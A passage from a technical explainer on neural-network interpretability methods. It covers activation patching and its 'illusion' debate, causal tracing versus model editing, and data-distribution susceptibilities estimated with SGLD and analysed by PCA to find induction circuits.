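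Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs

0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x.

The signal passes through h₃. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ would affect the output but is always zero. If we patch the run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5, along a direction made of equal parts h₁ and h₂, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ would give the same output, but this patch left h₃ unchanged. The output changed because the difference in h₁ between the two runs moved h₂ to a value it never takes on real inputs.

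Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the IOI circuit, an MLP layer lies between the heads that signal which name to avoid and the heads that use this signal, and earlier work had found no significant role for the layer. Using DAS, they nevertheless found a direction in it along which patching reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction was 13.5%. When they replaced the layer's whole activation, the logit difference rose by 8%. They also ran DAS on the residual stream at the same depth. Patching along the resulting direction reduced the difference by 140.7%, enough to give the wrong name the higher logit on average, and by 127.5% after a comparable removal.

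Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so they argue that a genuine representation will usually have an ignored part too. A test that removes this part would then reject good explanations along with bad ones. In the same toy network, they remove the ignored part of h₃, which actually carries the signal, and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

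That number depends on leaving the remaining piece of the direction at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5 again. But the mixture of h₁ and h₂ then passes the test too, because only one direction has any effect in a network with a single output, so the toy network can't show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch made GPT-2 small choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, though the model normally does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failed search, since they routinely reach much higher rates in their own studies, around 85% in one case. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the log-odds by half is important even if it seldom changes the answer on its own.

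The whole-layer patch seems the better evidence here, because it doesn't depend on splitting a direction into parts. If the layer normally carried the signal, replacing its entire activation should have moved the answer at least as far as replacing one direction in it. DAS is still worth using, though. It was the best method in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark for finding the variables a model computes with, whereas the features of sparse autoencoders, a popular way of splitting activations into interpretable parts, did no better than single neurons. But it is sensible to patch the whole component as well, and to be suspicious if the effect disappears.

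A patch can activate an unused pathway even when the experimenter hasn't searched for the best direction. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, and added the average difference between the classes to an example of class B. The network then answered A, but the change came from a unit that is off for every natural example of either class. As a partial remedy, they trained DAS to keep patched activations close to natural ones that share the same values of the relevant variables. On a synthetic task, this cut a measure of the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 and left accuracy above 99%. They caution that a hidden pathway may still be active when the departures are smaller, and they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. Nadaf's software includes a check based on this work, which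 flags patched activations that lie far from the normal range and treats them as suspect if their effect is large. The check is a useful warning, but a large effect doesn't prove that the pathway was abnormal.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Using patching to find where a model stores a fact may not help in choosing where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the results of causal tracing, the denoising method that corrupts prompts with noise, with the success of edits in different MLP layers. When the edits replaced one stored fact with another, the tracing results did not help identify the best layer to edit. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing results were related to edit success, but the edited layer alone predicted success far better.

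Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for how editing a layer can change a fact the model recalls, even if that layer never stored it. A common editing method adds a rank-one matrix to an MLP layer's output weights. In GPT-2 XL, they found that this is approximately equivalent to intervening along one direction of the layer's activations. The edit can therefore work through a pathway that the model normally doesn't use.

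On this account, the localisation can be right even if editing succeeds in the "wrong" layer. Patching shows which activations carried the answer on these prompts, whereas editing tests which weights can be changed to override it, and many may work. But the localisation may also have been poor to begin with, because causal tracing relies on noise corruption, and Zhang and Nanda failed to reproduce its sharp peaks when they replaced words instead. The editing result can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does rule out using causal tracing alone to decide where to edit.

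### The need for a contrast

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" to show what a patching experiment can miss. Patching between them can find the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that recognise a political leader or prepare the model to name a country, because these do the same thing on both prompts. Changing the language of a prompt would reveal different components. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow contrasts for exploring a model and broad ones for confirming a finding. To confirm a circuit, one varies everything it supposedly responds to, noises all the components outside it and checks that the behaviour remains. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the kind of prompts tested.

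Before patching can begin, an analyst therefore needs to have a behaviour in mind and a pair of inputs, one that elicits it and one that doesn't. Automated search has the same requirement, because it starts from a task and its corrupted prompts. In some cases the pairs already exist. Nadaf points out that reward models learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which can serve directly as the two inputs, though the answers may differ in length, tone and content all at once. For most functions inside a language model, someone has to write the pairs. An analyst who had never thought of repeated word pairs would have no reason to compare "Prior Art" with "Prior Work", and could patch the model on many other tasks without learning what heads 1:6 and 1:7 do.

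## Measuring the response to a change in the data distribution

When perturbing the data distribution, an analyst can use any body of text, or any single token in it, as a probe, without having to write a pair of contrasting texts. An analyst could therefore measure how head 1:6 responds to every token in a collection of patents without already suspecting that repeated word pairs matter. However, the method requires a longer chain of definitions and much more computation than ablation or patching.

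The idea comes from physics, where researchers study the inside of a material by disturbing it slightly and measuring its response. The magnetic susceptibility of a piece of iron, for example, is the rate at which its magnetisation changes with a weak applied magnetic field. In a neural network, researchers shift the data distribution instead of the field and measure how a quantity tied to one component changes.

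### From a data shift to a covariance

With a fraction h of the training data drawn from the probe distribution q′, the loss is

L_h(w) = L(w) + h ΔL(w), with ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w).

If q′ is legal text, ΔL(w) is how much worse the network with weights w predicts legal text than ordinary training text.

Training produces a single weight setting, w*. To define a response, Baker and colleagues instead consider a probability distribution over weight settings, the posterior:

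p_h(w) = exp(−nβ L_h(w)) · π(w) / Z_h.

Here π is a prior distribution over the weights, Z_h is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, n is the number of training examples, and β is the inverse temperature, which the experimenter chooses. Only the product nβ matters in this formula, and it controls how strongly the posterior favours low loss. At nβ = 30, a weight setting whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's is about a twentieth as probable, if both have the same prior probability. When β = 1 and the loss is measured on n actual examples, this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

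Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, give two reasons for averaging over a posterior instead of evaluating everything at w*. First, they expect the way a model computes its answers to be reflected in how the loss changes around w*, which cannot be seen from its value at w* alone but is captured by an average over nearby settings. Second, one can differentiate the average with respect to the data distribution.

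The quantity to average, called the observable, should concern only one component C. Split the weights into those of the component, v, and all the others, u, with trained values v* and u*. The observable is

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) · [L(w) − L(w*)].

The delta function δ restricts the average to settings in which every weight outside the component keeps its trained value, so the average measures the extra loss caused by varying the component alone. For head 1:6, this means slightly changing only its query, key, value and output matrices and recording how much the loss over the training text rises.

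The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of this observable changes as the probe data enter the mixture, divided by nβ. Writing ⟨φ⟩_h for the average of φ over the posterior p_h,

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h / dh, at h = 0.

It might seem that one has to fit the network to several mixtures to find this derivative. In fact a short calculation removes the need. The average is

⟨φ⟩_h = (1/Z_h) ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβ L_h(w)) π(w) dw.

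Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −nβ ΔL(w), which contributes −nβ⟨φ ΔL⟩. The constant Z_h also depends on h, and differentiating 1/Z_h contributes +nβ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Together, at h = 0,

d⟨φ⟩_h / dh = −nβ (⟨φ ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩),

and dividing by nβ gives

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL].

Both averages in the covariance use the original posterior, without the probe data. Physicists call this identity the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, although Wang and colleagues note that the name applies only loosely to this version. The primer *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) traces the statisticians' version to a 1996 paper by Gustafson.

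A case with only two weight settings shows why the identity holds. Suppose the two are equally probable. One has φ = 0.1 and ΔL = −0.1, the other has φ = 0.3 and ΔL = +0.1. The average of φ is 0.2, the covariance is 0.01, and so χ = −0.01. Mixing in the probe data multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−nβh ΔL), before rescaling, so the setting that predicts the probe data relatively well gains probability. That is also the setting with the lower φ, so the average of φ falls. With nβ = 30:

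| Mixture fraction h | Actual change in the average of φ | Change predicted from χ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0030 | −0.0030 |
| 0.1 | −0.029 | −0.030 |
| 1 | −0.0995 | −0.300 |

The prediction is very accurate for small shifts but fails for a complete switch to the probe data, because a susceptibility is a slope and doesn't show where the curve bends. For the complete switch, it predicts an average of −0.1, which is impossible because φ is at least 0.1 in both settings.

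To find out without retraining how head 1:6 would respond to more legal text, one varies the trained weights at random and checks whether the variations that raise φ also tend to raise the loss on legal text relative to ordinary text. The result describes how the posterior average would change. Actual training, however, follows one path to one weight setting, and only retraining can show whether the resulting network changes in the same way.

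### One token at a time

The probe distribution can also consist of a single token y in a single context x. If ℓ_xy(w) = −log p(y | x, w) is the loss on that token, its susceptibility is

χ_xy = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L].

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, describe this as the component's first-order response to giving that token in that context more weight in the data. The covariance is linear in ΔL, so the response to any larger body of text is just the average over its tokens:

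χ = average of χ_xy over (x, y) drawn from q′.

The per-token values determine the response to every possible mixture, so one doesn't have to choose the probe distributions in advance. The values average to zero over the training distribution q, because mixing q with itself changes nothing.

Baker and colleagues checked that the averaging works in practice. For every head and dataset in their 3-million-parameter network, they compared the susceptibility measured on a mixture with the average of the per-token values. The correlation was 0.958. The mixture contained 10% probe data, so the per-token averages should have been ten times the mixture values, and the fitted slope was 9.79.

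They also used the decomposition to explain why head 0:1 responded far more negatively than other heads to computer code, but not to court opinions or technical discussions. Most of its negative response came from the space token, on which its average susceptibility was −1.89, compared with −1.49 for head 0:0. With about 43,000 spaces in the sample of code, that difference accounts for roughly 17,000 of the 60,000-unit gap between the two heads' negative totals. A token's susceptibility also depends on its context. For head 0:0, the token "to" usually has a positive susceptibility in English sentences and a negative one inside the LaTeX command for an arrow.

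### Expression and suppression

If changes to a head that raise the loss on text in general also tend to make "Art" less probable after the second "Prior", the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. One would expect this if the head helps to predict "Art", so Baker and colleagues say that the head *expresses* the continuation. If such changes instead make "Art" more probable, the susceptibility is positive, and they say that the head *suppresses* the continuation, either by predicting something else or simply by lowering the probability of this token.

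The shift in the data also explains the signs. Giving "Art" more weight makes the posterior put less probability on changes that harm the prediction of "Art". If those changes also raise the general loss, the average extra loss goes down, which is why the sign is negative.

Before analysing their measurements, Baker and colleagues standardise them by subtracting each head's average over all tokens. Zero then marks the average token, which is not the same as a token the head has no effect on. A network with just two weights, a and b, makes the difference plain. Let training set both to zero, and let half of all tokens have loss a² and the other half have loss b². The overall loss is then (a² + b²)/2. Taking weight a as the component and working through the definition gives, up to a factor that is the same for both kinds of token,

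χ = −0.75/(nβ)² for tokens with loss a²,

χ = +0.75/(nβ)² for tokens with loss b².

The negative value fits the reading, because weight a is used to predict the first group of tokens. But the positive value is just as large, even though weight a has no influence on the tokens in the second group. Their value is positive because increasing their share of the data reduces the share of the tokens that constrain a. A positive susceptibility can therefore mean that a component opposes a continuation, or only that it affects that continuation less than it affects the average token.

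The reading is probably more useful for comparing heads than for judging one head alone. On patent text, the values for heads 1:0 to 1:5 move in the positive direction on induction patterns, as suppression would imply, but the values for the induction head 1:6 also do so to a lesser extent. In a preliminary search, Baker and colleagues found no simple connection with neurons that directly raise or lower the logits of particular tokens. A head that "suppresses" in their sense may therefore not resemble the negative name movers of the IOI circuit.

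### Hidden walls in a magnet

The Ising model, a standard model of a magnet, is a case where one can check what responses reveal, because the experimenter builds the structure. It is a square grid of spins, each +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins tend to align. A configuration w has energy

H(w) = −(sum of s_i · s_j over neighbouring pairs),

and its probability is proportional to exp(−βH(w)). At small β (high temperature) the spins are almost independent. At large β they nearly all point the same way. The change comes at a critical value of about 0.44, near which a disturbance at one spin can reach across the whole grid.

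Elliott and Murfet took a 20 by 20 grid of spins and removed all but one site from the column down its middle, so that the two halves connect only through that site. They chose a probe spin in the left half and computed its covariance with the total spin of each half, using 20,000 random configurations at each of several values of β. By the same identity as before, β times this covariance is the rate at which a half's total spin would change in response to a weak magnetic field applied only at the probe.

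Around β = 0.35, the covariance with the left half was more than 25 times as large as that with the right half, which shows which side of the wall the probe was on. At β below 0.2, both covariances were small. Near the critical value, correlations passed through the gap and the ratio fell toward 1. Beyond it, both covariances collapsed, but only because the simulation got stuck with all the spins pointing one way. In the true distribution they would be large.

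In another experiment, Elliott and Murfet put walls around the edge of the grid and a horizontal wall across its right half. This made a large open region A on the left and two regions on the right, B above the horizontal wall and C below it, that could interact only through A. With two probe spins in each region, the covariances at β = 0.44 were roughly as follows.

| Probe spin | With region A | With region B | With region C |
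|---|---|---|---|
| Upper part of A | 25–41 | 15 | 3 |
| Lower part of A | 25–41 | 4 | 13 |
| Either spin in B | 11–16 | 25–41 | 0–1 |
| Either spin in C | 11–16 | 0–1 | 25–41 |

Someone given only this table could work out that there are three regions, that a barrier separates B from C, and that one of the probes in A is closer to B than the other probe is. In a neural network, the regions correspond to components, the probe spins to tokens in context, and the table to the response matrix.

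The comparison also shows two ways the method could mislead. First, the same wall was obvious at β = 0.35 and nearly invisible close to 0.44, so measuring a network at only one value of nβ may miss structure that another value would reveal. Second, a strong covariance in the grid means a short or open path, because a spin acts only on its neighbours. In a transformer, all components read from and write to the same residual stream, and two heads may respond alike without either one using the other's output.

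Elliott and Murfet cite a theoretical result that relates more directly to computation. It concerns noisy Turing machines, which are idealised computers whose instructions can vary continuously. If a controller in such a machine calls one subroutine for one class of symbols and another subroutine for a different class, the block of the response matrix that pairs each subroutine with the other's symbols has rank at most two, so its entries vary in at most two independent ways. The responses therefore reflect the program's division into subroutines, at least when the program is known to have that form.

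### The local learning coefficient

The average extra loss has a meaning of its own in singular learning theory, the mathematical theory of models in which many weight settings give the same predictions. Multiplied by nβ, it estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC):

λ(w*) = nβ · [⟨L⟩ − L(w*)],

where the average is over settings near w*. The LLC measures how many directions in weight space the data pin down, and how firmly. If the loss rises as w² when one moves a weight w away from its trained value, that weight contributes 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, so that the bottom of the valley is much flatter, the weight contributes 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. An ordinary statistical model, in which the data pin down each of d parameters quadratically, has an LLC of d/2. Neural networks usually have flatter directions and a lower value.

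When several solutions have the same loss, the coefficient determines which of them has the most posterior probability, according to *Patterning* (2026). For example, one network might store "Prior Art" as a fixed association while another copies it by induction. Even if their losses are equal, one can have a higher posterior probability because its parameters can vary in more directions without raising the loss.

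Letting only the weights of component C vary gives the component's LLC, which nβ⟨φ_C⟩ measures up to a constant. Baker and colleagues therefore describe a susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC as the data shift. This description is only approximate, because adding the probe data shifts the posterior and also replaces the loss that defines the LLC with the loss on the new mixture. A susceptibility includes the shift in the posterior but still measures the extra loss on the original data.

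In the two-weight network, if tokens with loss a² receive slightly more weight, the loss becomes (1 + h)a²/2 + (1 − h)b²/2. Weight a still contributes exactly 1/2 to the LLC, because the posterior narrows to match the steeper valley. The LLC doesn't change, yet the susceptibility is −0.75/(nβ)².

Structured responses don't establish that a loss landscape is non-quadratic. The two-weight network is exactly quadratic, and its responses still separate the tokens that depend on a from those that depend on b. In the primer, Elliott and Murfet show that the LLC doesn't respond to the data at leading order in a perfectly quadratic valley, and they take the structured responses in Baker and colleagues' network as direct evidence that its landscape is not quadratic. Neural networks almost certainly do have non-quadratic landscapes, but the method doesn't need one to tell components apart, which is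 good news for anyone who only wants to find them.

### Drawing the samples

The posterior of a network with millions of weights is far too large to compute, and most of it concerns networks quite unlike the trained one. Baker and colleagues therefore work with a localised posterior. They replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, which gives

p(w) proportional to exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²),

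where L_n is the loss on a finite sample of text and γ sets how strongly the Gaussian holds the weights near w*.

To draw samples from this distribution they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting at w*, each step is

w ← w − (ε/2) · [nβ · (gradient of the loss on a small batch) + γ(w − w*)] + noise,

with noise of variance ε. The gradient pulls the weights toward low loss, the γ term pulls them back toward the trained values, and the noise keeps them moving. If the step is small enough, the settings visited along the way behave like draws from the localised posterior. It is ordinary training with a leash and deliberate jitter.

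For the network with 3 million parameters, Baker and colleagues used γ = 300, nβ = 30 and a step size of ε = 0.001. They ran four independent chains of 200 draws each with batches of 64 texts, and mixed in probe data at a fraction of 0.1. For per-token susceptibilities, they reduced the draws to 100 per chain and the batch size to 16. Gordon and colleagues used a preconditioned version of SGLD, which adapts the step size to each weight.

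Because the observable contains a delta function, the estimate needs two kinds of sample. A restricted chain moves only the weights of the component, say head 1:6, while a full chain moves every weight in the network. Write K = L_n(w) − L_n(w*) for the extra loss and D = ℓ_xy(w) − L_n(w) for the relative loss on the token. The estimate is

χ ≈ −(restricted average of K·D) + (restricted average of K) · (full average of D).

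The restriction applies to K, so both averages that involve K come from the restricted chain. But shifting the data changes the posterior over all the weights, and the full average of D accounts for that. Rearranging the formula gives

χ ≈ −(restricted covariance of K and D) + (restricted average of K) · (full average of D − restricted average of D).

The full average of D depends on the token but not on the component, so every head's responses contain the same pattern over tokens, scaled by that head's average extra loss. This may partly explain why different heads give such similar responses to most tokens.

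The formula also leaves out the ratio Z_C/Z that appears in the exact susceptibility, where Z_C is the normalising constant of the restricted posterior and Z that of the full one. Nobody computes this ratio in practice. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) proves its theorems about the exact quantity but drops the ratio in its experiments. For a given head, the ratio is the same for every token, so it rescales that head's responses without altering their pattern. Gordon and colleagues remove it by subtracting the mean of each head's responses over tokens and dividing by their standard deviation, but then one can no longer tell how strongly each head responds overall.

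Comparing magnitudes between probe distributions is also unsafe because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the scale of h is arbitrary, and a probe distribution very unlike the training data may give large values just by being further from it.

### What it costs

For one checkpoint of a model, Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost grows as

m · C · (T + kF),

where m is the number of components, C is the number of SGLD samples (of the order of 100), T is the cost of a training step, k is the number of probe datasets and F is the cost of a forward pass. Ablating the same components on the same datasets costs about m·k·F. So susceptibilities are at least a hundred times as expensive, and most of the difference comes from having to sample each component separately.

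Baker and colleagues ran the method on all 384 attention heads in each of two larger models from the Pythia family. Analyzing one checkpoint cost about $2,000 for the model with 410 million parameters and about $5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion. Following a model through training requires many checkpoints, so the total comes close to the cost of training the model. Even for the smallest network, which has 3 million parameters, the per-token measurements for four training runs occupied sixteen A100 processors for 50 hours each.

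Baker and colleagues see no practical or theoretical obstacle to scaling to 10 billion parameters, and based on preliminary work they think a subset of the heads may be enough. They are less sure that the results will be as easy to interpret, since larger models learn more complicated patterns.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

Baker and colleagues say that the main limitation of their method is the quality of the sampling, and that the effect of the sampler's settings on the estimates remains poorly understood. Two of these settings, nβ and γ, determine the precision (inverse variance) of the localised posterior, which is nβ·c + γ along a direction where the loss has curvature c. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the localising Gaussian outweighs the data wherever c is below 10. In the flattest directions, the data have little effect, and the weights vary with a standard deviation of about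 0.06 (1/√300) whatever the text. The weights move furthest in these directions, so the choice of γ partly determines what the method measures. Some evidence also suggests that common settings move the weights too far from their trained values.

Another problem is that successive SGLD samples resemble each other. With 400 independent draws, the random error in an estimated correlation is about 0.05. If the draws are so similar that they carry only as much information as 40 independent ones, the error is about 0.16, and weak responses can't be distinguished from noise. Running several chains helps, but Baker and colleagues say it only partly solves the problem. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also recommends several independent chains, and optionally discards the first draws of each.

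The theory assumes that w* is a minimum of the loss, but real training stops before reaching one. Elliott and Murfet note that this gap affects applications of singular learning theory to neural networks generally. It could matter here because a chain that starts on a slope will drift downhill. Many losses then fall together, and the estimator would count this shared decrease as covariance, even though it comes from unfinished training and not from how the network is organised.

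Weights near a minimum for ordinary text may be far from one for computer code, so Baker and colleagues use a mixture with only 10% probe data. This keeps the imagined shift small but does little to improve the estimate, because ΔL and the covariance are both proportional to the mixture fraction. With the same samples, a fraction of 0.01 would give the same pattern of responses at a tenth of the size. A small fraction matters when using the susceptibility to predict the effect of an actual change in the data, as the failed prediction at h = 1 shows.

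Even perfect sampling would leave a gap between the estimate and the quantity in the theory. The theory uses the population loss, an average over the unknown distribution that produced the text, while any calculation has to use the loss on a finite dataset. Elliott and Murfet justify the substitution in two ways. One stays entirely with the finite dataset. Give each example i a weight ρ_i in the loss, initially 1. The same differentiation as before then yields

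d⟨φ⟩ / dρ_i = −β · Cov[φ, ℓ_i],

where both the average and the covariance refer to the posterior for that dataset. This holds exactly, however flat the loss landscape is and however badly the model fits. For whole-network observables, the estimate therefore always answers a definite question: how would the posterior average change if this example counted for slightly more?

The other justification connects the estimate to the population value. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) conjectured such a link for a closely related quantity, the covariance between the losses on two examples. Elliott and Murfet report a proof, in a companion paper, that the estimated susceptibility converges to the population value and that its bias vanishes as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero. This result doesn't establish how large the error is at nβ = 30 or cover the errors that SGLD adds, so the statement about reweighting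 the data in hand is firmer.

### Influence functions

An older method asks a similar question about individual training examples. An influence function estimates how giving one training example more weight would change a model, for instance its loss on a test example. Classically, one computes how far the minimum of the loss would move and multiplies by the slope of the quantity of interest:

influence = −(gradient of φ) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of ΔL),

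with all gradients taken at w*. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

If the observable is the loss on a test example and the probe is a single training example, the susceptibility becomes

χ = −Cov[ℓ_test, ℓ_train],

which is the Bayesian influence function, apart from a constant factor and conventions about subtracting averages. It is negative when the variations that harm one prediction also harm the other, so that more weight on the training example should improve the test prediction. Elliott and Murfet show that when the loss has an ordinary quadratic minimum, the susceptibility equals the classical influence divided by nβ, plus smaller terms.

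One can estimate the covariance from samples without inverting H. This helps with neural networks, whose loss is usually flat in some directions, so H has zero eigenvalues and H⁻¹ doesn't exist. Those who use classical influence functions have to approximate or adjust the inverse. However, flat directions dominate the covariance. For a quadratic minimum, each direction contributes in inverse proportion to its curvature, since the posterior spreads furthest where the loss rises slowly. An example whose loss changes along such a direction will have a large influence, because the model can change its prediction on that example with little increase in loss elsewhere.

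The susceptibility of a component can't be obtained just by changing the test quantity in a classical influence function. The extra loss L(w) − L(w*) has zero slope at a minimum, so its classical influence is exactly zero for every training example. The remaining response is the smaller one, of order 1/(nβ)², that appeared in the two-weight network. It depends on how the loss curves as the component varies, which the classical formula leaves out.

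The choice of observable also determines how much computation is needed. One set of samples is enough to compute the losses on all the test examples, because each sample is a complete network that one can evaluate on any example. Component observables need a separate restricted chain for every component. Wang and colleagues applied susceptibilities to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, but their observables were losses on parts of a benchmark, not the extra loss from varying particular heads. They showed that one can measure responses to individual training examples at that scale, but the largest model on which Baker and colleagues report measuring every attention head has 1.4 billion parameters.

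## Finding functional groups from many measured responses

One susceptibility describes how one head responds to one piece of data. To find groups of heads that work on the same thing, researchers compare many susceptibilities in a response matrix, which has a row for each token in its context and a column for each component. Elliott and Murfet's matrix for a magnet had only six rows and three columns, so the magnet's regions could be identified by eye. Baker and colleagues needed statistics because they measured 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets.

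They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds a set of weights over the columns, called loadings, such that the weighted sum of a row's entries, called the row's score, varies as much as possible from row to row. PCA then finds a second set of weights, at right angles to the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. Each set of weights defines a principal component, which is a pattern in the table and not a part of the network.

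### A response matrix worked by hand

The following numbers are invented. They give the responses of four heads to four tokens.

| Token | 1:0 | 1:1 | 1:6 | 1:7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Art" after the second "Prior" | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Ending of a word new to the text | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Start of a word | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Space | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The first principal component gives every head the weight ½, so the four tokens score 10, 10, −10 and −10. The squares of these scores add up to 400. The squares of all the entries in the table add up to 408, so this component accounts for 98% of the variance. The second principal component has weights −½, −½, ½ and ½, which give scores of −2, 2, 0 and 0. The squares of these scores add up to 8, so it accounts for the remaining 2%.

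From the first pattern alone, the four heads all appear to do the same thing. The second pattern sorts them into two pairs and shows which tokens the pairs treat differently. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 have positive entries for "Art", but these are smaller than the entries for the other two heads. The second pattern shows only this difference. The positive loadings of heads 1:6 and 1:7 and the negative score of "Art" therefore don't establish that these heads express the continuation, although that combination of signs would normally suggest it.

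A pattern's share of the variance also depends on what else is in the table. If an analyst had measured only the first two tokens, every column would average 5. Subtracting that average would leave the rows (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1), and the distinction between the pairs would account for all of the variance instead of 2%.

### Patterns in the text as factors of the table

Baker and colleagues explain such groupings by patterns in the training text that they call modes. Gordon and colleagues give a small example about what follows a full stop, with three equally common contexts. A capitalised word always follows the first context, a new line always follows the second, and either is equally likely to follow the third.

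| Continuation | First context | Second context | Third context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| New line | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Singular value decomposition decomposes a table like this into a sum of simpler patterns, or modes, each pairing some contexts with some continuations. This table has two modes. The stronger one (singular value 0.71) covers all three contexts and both continuations. The weaker one (0.58) contrasts capitalised words with new lines and gives no weight to the ambiguous third context.

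A change in the data strengthens some modes and weakens others, and each head responds to each mode by some amount. The response matrix X is then a product:

X = C P.

C records how strongly each row of data involves each mode, and P records how each head responds to each mode. In the invented example, the first mode is about word boundaries, and the second contrasts new word endings with repeated pairs. The rows of C are (1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the rows of P are (5, 5, 5, 5) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). The response of head 1:0 to "Art" is therefore 1 · 5 + (−1) · (−1) = 6.

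C depends only on the data and P depends on the network, but an analyst can measure only their product, and different factors can give the same product. The table would be exactly the same if the heads instead responded to one mode by (6, 6, 4, 4) and to another by (4, 4, 6, 6), and if "Art" involved only the first mode, the new word ending only the second, and the other two tokens minus one half of each. Baker and colleagues therefore claim only that PCA recovers mixtures of modes, or a coarse version of them. A layer with eight heads also can't have more than eight principal components, far fewer than the number of patterns in English, let alone in English and computer code.

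The derivation by Gordon and colleagues assumes that the perturbation changes which tokens follow a context but not how common the contexts are. That is false for a shift toward legal text, so they derive a version for single tokens. In this version, a token's row is a sum over modes, each weighted by how far that mode accounts for the token following its context, minus a constant. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar rows. But two tokens can also have similar rows because the network doesn't respond to whatever distinguishes them. Nobody can compute the modes of real text, because that would require the probability of every token after every context. The link between modes and measured groups is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that no one has checked directly on a language model.

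### The induction circuit in the second principal component

Baker and colleagues applied PCA to their transformer with 3 million parameters and sixteen attention heads. They had trained it on part of the Pile, a public collection of text, and took their probe data from thirteen of the Pile's subsets. These include code, web pages, patents, court opinions, scientific papers, mathematics problems and emails from the energy company Enron. They standardised each column and analysed the two layers separately.

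| Principal component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word segmentation |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Bracket matching |

To interpret a principal component, they counted how many of the tokens with the most extreme scores belonged to each of six categories: word starts, word parts, word endings, induction patterns, spacing and closing brackets.

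The first principal component loads about equally on every head. Word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets tend to have positive responses, while word starts and spaces tend to have negative ones. Baker and colleagues infer that the network has learned to divide a stream of tokens into words, and compare this with how infants begin to learn a language. Their inference may well be right, but a pattern shared by every head can't help locate a function. The pattern's size also isn't good evidence of its importance, because the estimator itself adds a common pattern over tokens to every head's responses.

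The second principal component has positive loadings on heads 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7, and negative loadings on the other eleven. The positive heads are the five that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit. If the signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of this match would be 1 in 65,536. Among the tokens, word endings score positively and induction patterns score negatively. Baker and colleagues conclude that the circuit expresses induction patterns while the remaining heads suppress them, and that the roles are reversed for word endings. As in the invented table, expression and suppression must be relative to the other heads here, because the first principal component shifts every head's response to induction patterns in the positive direction. This happened even to induction head 1:6 on patent text.

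The effect is tiny. A share of 0.39% means that in layer 1 this pattern typically moves a head's response by about 0.06 standard deviations. Baker and colleagues redrew the tokens ten times and found that the loadings barely changed, which rules out an accident in the choice of tokens but not errors in the sampling of weights.

They also trained three more networks from different random starting points. Ablation work had already identified the circuit in each of them.

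| Network | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The paper's best evidence is that in all four networks, the heads with positive loadings on the second principal component were those of the induction circuit. The circuit is in different heads in each network, and each network required new weight samples, so neither a quirk of head 1:6 nor a chance result in one sampling run can explain the finding.

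The claim to have found a whole circuit needs some care, though. Each layer had its own analysis, so no single principal component contains both 0:1 and 1:6. Baker and colleagues connect the two layers because the same kinds of token are prominent in both. This is sensible, but it doesn't show that 1:6 uses the output of 0:1.

A second analysis put all sixteen heads in one table, where each row was a whole dataset at one of 29 points in training. Three principal components explained 98% of the variance. The second had strongly negative loadings on 1:0 to 1:5 and a strongly positive one on 0:1. The third had strongly negative loadings on 1:6 and 1:7 and a strongly positive one on 0:5. The analysis again separated the induction heads from the rest of layer 1, but it didn't group the circuit's five heads together.

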